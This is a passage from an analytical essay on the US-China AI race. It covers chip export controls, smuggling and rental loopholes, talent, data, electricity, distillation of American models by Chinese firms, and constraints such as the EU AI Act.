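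That month the Biden administration also announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide limits on chip sales. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. It tightened other controls, including those on the H20, but in December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. BIS's *News and Updates* gives the conditions set in January 2026. The seller must show that exports won't reduce supply to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own customers. The US government also takes 25% of the sale.

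*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured how much allowing H200 sales to China could narrow the gap in chip performance. Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20 but only 3.54 times that of the H200. The original 2022 rule would coincidentally have left the same 3.54-fold gap. These ratios ignore memory and apply only if the sales go ahead, and Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. The permission also loses value as newer chips appear, since Nvidia's Rubin is about nine times as fast as the H200.

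### Smuggling and renting

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate relies largely on indictments and news reports, which cover only detected smuggling. The median is somewhat higher than other estimates, but the ranges overlap. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, had already concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly.

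China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the difference of over $3 billion "consistent with" smuggling. Trade records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as how each country classifies goods in transit.

Chipmaking tools also get past export controls. In February 2026 the American manufacturer Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending, without a licence, about $126 million of equipment through South Korea to a restricted Chinese company.

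For Chinese companies, renting advanced chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them and, until recently, appeared to be legal. The October 2023 rule barred exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It didn't expressly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold a Chinese company time on them. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

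In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk discussion, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024 was about the same. Patel also named ByteDance as a top customer of the American cloud providers Oracle and Google. The smuggling estimate excludes this rented capacity because it covers only chips that physically entered China. Chinese developers therefore have more compute than China's 10% share suggests, but nobody has published a good figure for how much more.

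### The autumn 2026 rule on rentals

BIS began closing this route in May 2026, when it issued guidance that a licence requirement for companies headquartered in China had applied all along. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026), data centres that had received chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice.

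The full rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the capacity of 758 H100s or 223 B300s. Linked data centres count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

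The threshold leaves room for small training runs. At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s could complete a run the size of R1's in about five months. A run ten times larger, which is Epoch AI's guess for the size of o1's, would take more than four years. The rule has a large exception for data centres inside the United States, where a Chinese company could still rent chips if an American provider were willing.

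Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, so the rule's full effect can't be visible yet. The first reports concern Z.ai and Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times based on anonymous sources, reports that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November. Z.ai missed that date and instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size. A source said the new rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

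Headlines often conflated two causes. The source blamed the delay so far partly on American firms' safeguards against distillation. The rule took effect only in the second half of November, so it can hardly explain why Z.ai missed a November release, and its effect on GLM-5.5 is a forecast.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months. A source said that if it lost all foreign access, the interval could grow to a year or more, with Kimi K4 arriving around mid-2027, and that capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, but under the new rule, European providers above the threshold would also need permission.

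Providers seem to have lost customers already. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asia since the curbs.

### Whether the controls sustain the lead

American firms clearly have more computing power, which very likely helps them stay ahead. It is harder to say how much of the advantage comes from export controls, because American firms also have far more money. MiniMax and Z.ai would have bought fewer chips than Anthropic in 2025 even without the controls.

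The best evidence that the export controls work comes from companies that tried to get more compute and couldn't. eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* summarizes a 2025 Financial Times report that DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, as officials had urged. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they never managed a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for answering users. It would have had less reason to try Huawei's chips if Nvidia's best had been freely on sale. Moonshot had a similar problem in 2026, when it had $150 million to spend on compute and was looking for a supplier.

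Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Such remarks deserve some weight because companies are usually reluctant to admit that they are behind. But companies can also use a chip shortage to excuse a late model, and complaining about it may encourage Beijing to provide subsidies or Washington to relax its chip export rules.

American advocates of controls can exaggerate as well. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee on Anthropic's behalf that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor in the race. Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls restrict. Chhabra also cited testimony by US officials that American-designed chips probably outnumbered Chinese ones by roughly 100 to one. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in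 2025 and Huawei made 800,000, a ratio of less than six to one. Including other American designers would raise the ratio, but it would remain far below 100 to one.

Critics of the controls make three main arguments. The first is that scarcity led Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied forks, the copies that programmers make of a public software project to work on it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of Chinese-linked language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American-linked ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards techniques that save compute.

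This suggests that Chinese developers responded to the controls, but it doesn't show that they built better models than they would have with more chips. A jump in forks can also have other causes. For example, DeepSeek released R1 four days after BIS published its rule on chip manufacturers on 16 January 2025.

The second argument is that the controls are building up China's chip industry by removing its main competitor. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of computing power, at least on paper, after official exports of the H20 paused. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that some provinces offer large data centres electricity subsidies of up to 50% for using domestic chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial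 revolution, but the technology reached America and continental Europe anyway. They see little evidence that a gap created by controls will last long.

But "long" in economic history can mean decades, while a lead in AI models is measured in months. Huawei can overtake Nvidia inside China and still make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The controls could well help America for the next few years and hurt it later.

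The third argument is that the controls leak. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, and rented chips add to that, the controls are much weaker than they look. That is a good reason to doubt that they have done much so far, but it doesn't follow that enforcing them would achieve nothing.

Past lags can't settle whether the export controls work. The gap was narrowest in January 2025, more than two years after the first controls, which counts against them. But DeepSeek reportedly trained its models of that period, including R1, on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule and BIS banned only in October 2023. R1 is therefore evidence about the first rule, which had a large loophole.

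The rental rule should be a better test because it affects some companies more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If access to American chips is decisive, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind during 2027, and DeepSeek should lose less ground. If all four fall behind by the same amount, the cause is more likely something they share, such as the distillation safeguards. If none fall behind, the controls matter less than their supporters believe. Moonshot would release Kimi K4 in about January 2027 on its usual schedule, so a delay until summer would be an early sign that it is falling behind.

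Another test is how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who calls this "the real benchmark going forward", expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term and China's industry to become harder to disrupt later. Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical for showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. A near-frontier model trained only on Huawei's chips would seriously weaken the case for the export controls.

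### Talent

Many of America's best AI researchers come from China, and most of them stay. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Chinese-origin researchers made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year.

The 87 are good evidence against a mass return, but they had already settled in America by 2019. They don't show whether today's students will make the same choice, or how many able people now never leave China. A head count also gives equal weight to all returnees from the United States, though a few, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, may matter more than the rest combined.

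Chhabra makes the stronger case for China. China produces far more science and engineering graduates than the United States and relies mainly on its own people, while America relies heavily on immigrants. A change in visa policy or political mood could therefore hurt America more than China. DeepSeek built its reputation largely with researchers trained in China. Qian accepts that some immigrants might leave America but doubts that this could change the ranking at the frontier within the short period that matters for a slowdown.

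American firms pay more than Chinese ones, but sources disagree about how much more. Qian says that Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Epoch AI compared pay for early-career researchers and found that OpenAI and Anthropic pay about $350,000 a year and DeepSeek pays between $100,000 and $200,000. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries were about twice as high. Qian's ratio might be right for senior staff or for packages that include shares, but the gap in junior salaries is far smaller.

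Talent also depends partly on chips. Qian lists the lack of compute for experiments as one reason Chinese firms struggle to recruit people from America. If that is right, narrowing the chip gap would also narrow the talent gap somewhat. But part of the talent gap is a difference in headcount. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

### Data

China's huge population, its surveillance system and a government that treats data as a national asset do little to help train a language model, though people who expect China to win on data usually point to them. Camera footage and payment records may help with face recognition or credit scoring, but a model can't learn to write software from them.

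Developers in both countries pre-train mostly on the same internet. Qian puts Chinese at about 1.1% of web content, but this understates how much people write in Chinese, since much of it is inside apps such as WeChat and Rednote, which outside crawlers can't read. The apps' owners could presumably use some of this text. But Tencent, which owns WeChat, isn't among the firms near the frontier, which suggests that private Chinese text isn't a decisive advantage.

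Post-training needs more specialised material, such as expert answers, hard problems whose solutions a computer can check, and simulated workplaces where a model can practise. According to Qian, the Chinese industry that supplies this material is at a very early stage compared with the American one. The shortage matters more as developers move their computing power into post-training, and it helps explain why some Chinese developers want the outputs of American models.

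Of the three inputs other than chips, specialised data may limit Chinese developers most today, but the shortage is fairly easy to fix. Chinese firms can hire engineers, doctors and lawyers to write programming problems and other tasks, probably for less than American firms pay, whereas making advanced chips requires a machine that only one Dutch company makes. Chinese firms would still need compute to train on these tasks.

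### Electricity

China trails the United States in language models even though it generates about twice as much electricity, and the difference in generation is growing. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and that it keeps a reserve of 80% to 100% above what it needs, compared with about 15% on American regional grids.

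These figures need some care. The first comes from a report on record solar and wind construction, and such plants produce much less on average than their full capacity. The reserve figure comes from a Fortune article about American experts' impressions of a trip to China. Qian adds that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that China still has less electricity per person than America. Even so, China has plenty of power for its AI chips.

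By a rough calculation, all of China's AI chips would use about 5% of the electricity from the power plants it built in 2024. The Horinger data centre uses 170 megawatts to run its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, China's stock of about two million H100-equivalents would need 4.2 gigawatts, before cooling. The new plants would supply 80 gigawatts if they produced only a fifth of their capacity on average.

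Chinese developers therefore have enough electricity to run inefficient chips, such as those in Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, and to run them for longer. But extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Huawei's entire chip output for 2026 would need less than two gigawatts.

Electricity could still affect the lead by slowing the Americans. Chhabra warns that a lack of power may constrain American data centres, though Anthropic would benefit from any policy that made power easier to get. So far the shortage hasn't stopped the leading companies from growing. But if OpenAI kept tripling its data-centre power every year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, it would need about 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027. On grids with thin reserves, that would be much harder to find than the first two gigawatts.

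## How Chinese developers keep close with less computing power

Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months, so a developer with a tenth as much would be about 20 months behind if capability depended only on compute. OpenAI's compute grows about 2.2-fold in seven months, so to trail by only that long, such a developer must make up the remaining factor of about 4.5 in other ways. This is a rough calculation, and richer firms such as Alibaba presumably have less to make up.

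An essay by Epoch AI considers three ways Chinese developers could keep close with less computing power: inventing more efficient methods, reproducing other developers' discoveries, and training on the outputs of stronger models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. A new method that halves everyone's costs, for example, leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

### Inventing more efficient methods

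Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses "algorithmic progress" to mean reaching the same capabilities with less computation. DeepSeek is the Chinese firm best known for it, and two of its techniques show what such progress saves.

The first is its version of the mixture of experts. In a "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores each expert for each token. The few highest-scoring experts process the token, along with shared experts that process every token, and the layer adds up their results. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the firm's technical report, V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

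A router can easily send too many tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. DeepSeek therefore adds a correction to each expert's score and adjusts it after every training step according to how many tokens the expert has been receiving. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, while the original scores still determine how much each one contributes. Sending each token to only some of the experts saves arithmetic but not storage, since the chips must hold all 1.6 trillion parameters in case a token needs them.

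DeepSeek's other technique does save memory. To write each new token, a model uses two sets of numbers stored for every earlier token: a key for judging whether that token is relevant now, and a value holding the information to pass on. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese chipmakers find hardest to get.

V4 merges the cache entries for several neighbouring tokens into one. A quick search picks out the merged entries most relevant to the current token, and the model reads only those and the unmerged entries for the most recent tokens. Some layers instead merge far more tokens into each entry and read all the merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that the previous model, V3.2, needed.

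*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that goes further by letting layers share cache entries and storing the entries at lower precision. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. A million tokens would take about 0.9 gigabytes. At the first model's rate, they would take about 390 gigabytes, too much for two of Huawei's 950DT chips to hold.

Training also takes less computation than it did. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches that of V4 Pro with a third of the parameters. By the rule of thumb used above for GigaChat 4, pre-training Flash took less than half as much computation, even though it was trained on 45 trillion tokens and V4 Pro on 33 trillion. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better training data. It reports no new algorithms in post-training, where it improved the model mainly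 by generating more practice tasks.

Invention probably doesn't help followers more than leaders. Scarcity may push a small developer towards risky ideas, since a failed gamble wastes less computing power when the training run is small. Memory savings are also worth more to a firm that can't buy enough memory. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American firms can use them too, while American firms keep many of their own secret. Testing ideas also takes computing power, and some inventions, such as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, save more as training runs grow. The Transformer came from Google, and reasoning models came from OpenAI. Epoch AI expects the companies with more computing power to innovate faster, if anything. DeepSeek's inventions probably explain the low price of Chinese models better than they explain the short lag.

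### Reproducing other developers' discoveries

OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1-preview when it announced the model. DeepSeek's R1 still beat several of o1-preview's scores within five months, and other developers released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement.

Much of the help comes from knowing that an approach works. A developer that has seen o1 work can put its whole effort into one approach, whereas OpenAI had to find out which of many was worth pursuing. R1 is imperfect evidence of this, though. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real delay between o1 and R1 was longer than the time between their announcements. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on o1's hidden reasoning, which, if true, would make R1 partly a case of distillation.

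In biology, a small academic team came close to matching a leading system with less compute and without that system's outputs to train on. In 2020 Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins, but at first it published only an outline of the design. Within seven months the academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, using about half as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

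Reproducing a rival's model also takes a minimum amount of time. If a training run takes three months, a developer that understood the rival's method on the day of release would still finish three months behind. The smallest gap recorded on Epoch AI's index is four months, which would leave only one month to work out the method.

However, American researchers also read Chinese papers, and staff move in both directions between rich and poor developers. The evidence that followers can skip experiments is also weaker than it first looked. The only sign was that MiniMax devoted a relatively high share of its spending to final training runs. Denain and Wu found that this share falls to about 12%, close to OpenAI's, when the company's Hailuo video models are excluded. That figure is a lower bound because they couldn't also exclude the cost of Hailuo's experiments.

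Epoch AI concludes that reproducing others' discoveries can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. That seems right, but reproduction doesn't have to make up the difference alone. It also best explains why the lag is so short, because a discovery can spread in months even if the chips needed to make it take years to accumulate.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In the strict sense, distillation trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model don't get those probabilities, so a developer copying a rival's closed model uses a cruder method. It sends the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers and trains the student to predict the remaining ones. The teacher can also write practice problems, clean up training text or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

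*Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained small Qwen3 models from a large one in about a tenth of the chip time that reinforcement learning would have taken. The large model's probabilities correct the small model at every token, while reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt. Alibaba could use those probabilities because it owned both models. A firm copying Claude or GPT from outside can't save chip time in the same way.

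A model can learn a lot from a stronger model's output if that output includes written-out reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Meta model on material from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Before this training, the small model scored 0.8% on school word problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3.4%, and training on written-out reasoning raised it to between 52% and 55%. The very low starting score suggests that the model was partly failing to answer in the expected form, so some of the gain may reflect better formatting rather than greater skill. On harder mathematics problems, training on reasoning added at most five points more than training on answers alone.

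In the best-known test, DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples from its own model, R1. The examples came to roughly four billion tokens, which is very little by pre-training standards. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME (a mathematics competition for American school pupils), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
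|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B copy | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter copy achieved about nine-tenths of R1's score on AIME and a slightly smaller share on GPQA. The smallest copy achieved little more than a third of R1's AIME score, and its 33.8% on GPQA, which has four options per question, is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It still scored 83.9% on MATH, so testing it only on MATH would have suggested that the copying had worked well.

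A small model can't hold everything a large one has learned, and the loss is greatest on the hardest questions. The copies also scored below R1 on every test at every size. Model size is less of a limit for Chinese firms at the frontier, whose models are very large. These firms can also continue training with reinforcement learning after copying, which the Qwen copies didn't get.

Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation lets a developer manage with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin. It includes human voters preferring GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, and such votes are a weak guide to performance on hard tasks. Still, distillation is the only method that clearly favours developers who are behind, since the leading developer has no stronger model to copy.

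### How much of the work distillation does

Specialists disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese firms. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from inside the American AI developer Zyphra, argues that training on another model's answers mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. It adds that another model's attempts are a poor substitute. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without copied reasoning, and this worked, though less efficiently. Zyphra distils from other models itself, so the writer has some interest in playing the practice down.

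*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, similarly argues that generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that the model being trained has to generate them itself. A firm that has copied a million good answers from Claude therefore still needs chips for reinforcement learning.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that copying American models must help Chinese developers, because well-run firms in a highly competitive market wouldn't otherwise put so much effort into it. It also cites the weakness of China's industry for expert training data. The Zyphra post replies that China has plenty of experts and could build that industry quickly. Both may be right, in which case losing access to American models would hurt Chinese developers most in the first year or two.

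No one can currently measure how much copied data has helped Chinese models. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and badly at abstract puzzles, but that could be because their developers copied programming skills from other models or because they prioritized programming.

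Hacking skills give a partial clue to how much Chinese developers copy from American models, because American firms restrict access to those skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was poor at attacking software because Anthropic's filters block such requests, which left little to copy. But by September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off general sale, so if the comparison is right, Z.ai probably developed much of that skill itself, which would count against the view that Chinese firms only copy.

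### The accusations

OpenAI told a congressional committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was still trying to "free ride" on American models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. Eleven days later came Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which gave figures. It accused three Chinese firms of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

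| Firm | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, programming, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic says that account data pointed to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with all three firms.

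If the figures are right, the effect would differ greatly between the firms. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges total 150 to 400 billion tokens, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, an American open model he worked on, had 20 billion. But DeepSeek, the most famous of the three firms, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, and Lambert expected those to have a negligible effect on its next model.

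On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA, made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been copying American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, they call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy. OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in July that it was too early to tell.

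In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China found that "much" of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. They also said that American companies help supply Chinese developers with training data. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* says these are data-labelling firms, so Chinese developers get some of their American help through ordinary sales.

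The public evidence doesn't establish that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Sixteen million exchanges would show large-scale copying, but not how much of a finished model came from it. The White House itself said in an April 2026 memorandum that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

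### The denials

China's Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It did not make clear whether it denies that the firms collected the outputs or only that doing so was wrong. Moonshot declined to comment, according to *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* in The Straits Times.

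In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian's sarcastic reply that the firm must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between the two releases. This is a good answer to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but a weaker one to the general charge that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude models' answers. Fable 5 had also been on sale for three days in June, older Claude models had been available for much longer, and a developer can add copied answers late in post-training.

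Other critics quoted by Shen pointed out that copyright doesn't cover a model's outputs. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but breaching those terms is less serious than the theft that American officials allege.

Chinese researchers do train models on the outputs of American ones, and some have published the details. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to improve a Qwen model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. These published projects are far smaller than the campaigns that Anthropic alleges, so they don't confirm its figures.

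According to the same review, an American official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and data.

### The defences

Hiding the model's reasoning is one of the older defences. OpenAI never showed o1's reasoning in full, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of copying. This works only partly. *The Distillation Game* found that models trained on summaries of the reasoning learned less than those trained on the full text, but still learned a fair amount.

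Since then, Anthropic has added software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests, and stricter checks on the types of account that copiers most often abuse. It is also trying to make outputs less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about suspected copying, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that developers also slow down accounts that seem to be collecting answers automatically.

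The anonymous source who told Reuters about the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 partly blamed these measures, which is one early sign that they hurt Chinese developers. Lambert still thinks that blocking distillation completely is almost impossible while companies sell access to their models, and much harder than restricting chips. A developer can keep its best model off the market, but then it gives up the revenue from that model.

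The US government's main response to distillation attacks so far is the threat of sanctions. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish offenders, and in July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of trade blacklisting. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plans would frighten Chinese developers much.

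### Whether a follower can overtake

A model distilled from another can surpass it if its developer trains it well afterwards. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, probably because Anthropic had trained it on Opus's outputs. Distillation also saves a developer compute that it can use on its own ideas. Bessent's claim in September that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", reported in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), is therefore too strong.

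To overtake the leaders, however, Chinese developers would need new ideas of their own, and having less compute hurts invention most. Epoch AI thinks developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. The leaders can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

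If DeepSeek made such a breakthrough and published it, as it usually does, American firms could reproduce it within months, as DeepSeek did with o1. They could then run it on far more hardware, so a Chinese lead would probably be brief unless the developer kept its method secret or the compute gap had narrowed.

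## Whether law and ethics slow developers in democracies

The best Chinese models are five to eight months behind American ones, so a rule that delayed American developers by six months would erase most of their lead. The effect of a constraint depends on whether it delays research, delays the release of finished models, raises the developer's costs or only restricts how customers use the model.

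These effects differ greatly in size. Research delays accumulate, so a rule that made research 10% slower would set the leading developer back more than a month every year. A delayed release sets the developer back a few weeks once, and it can keep improving the model while it waits. An extra expense matters only in proportion to the budget. A ban on a particular use, such as building face-recognition databases by scraping the web, does not make the model less capable.

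| Constraint | Research | Release | Cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | exempt before release, though lawyers could dispute this | possible delays in Europe | paperwork; fines up to 3% of turnover | nine banned practices |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | no delay | California requires a report first | paperwork; yearly audits in Illinois | no limit |
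| Copyright | no halt so far | no halt so far | $1.5 billion in one settlement | some outputs |
| EU privacy law | limits some training data | delays in Europe | dearer data | some limits |
| US order on Claude Fable 5 | foreign staff barred for two weeks or more | 19 days off the market | lost sales, new safeguards | more blocked requests |
| Firms' own safety limits | one pause of at least a few days | up to seven weeks for GPT-6.1 Astra | safety staff and compute | blocked requests |

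### The EU's AI Act

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to a model, order changes and fine the provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

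An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit checks, to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU's AI Act mostly does not restrict research. The European Commission says that research, development and prototyping before release are exempt. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act could already apply when a company uses an unreleased system internally, or when its staff in Europe use that system's output. American firms use some of their best models internally for weeks or months before selling them. If courts accepted Apollo's reading, the Act could therefore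 slow research.

So far the Commission's AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Some went to advanced developers and covered security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit that small can't examine many models, though it could also be slow to finish any case it opens.

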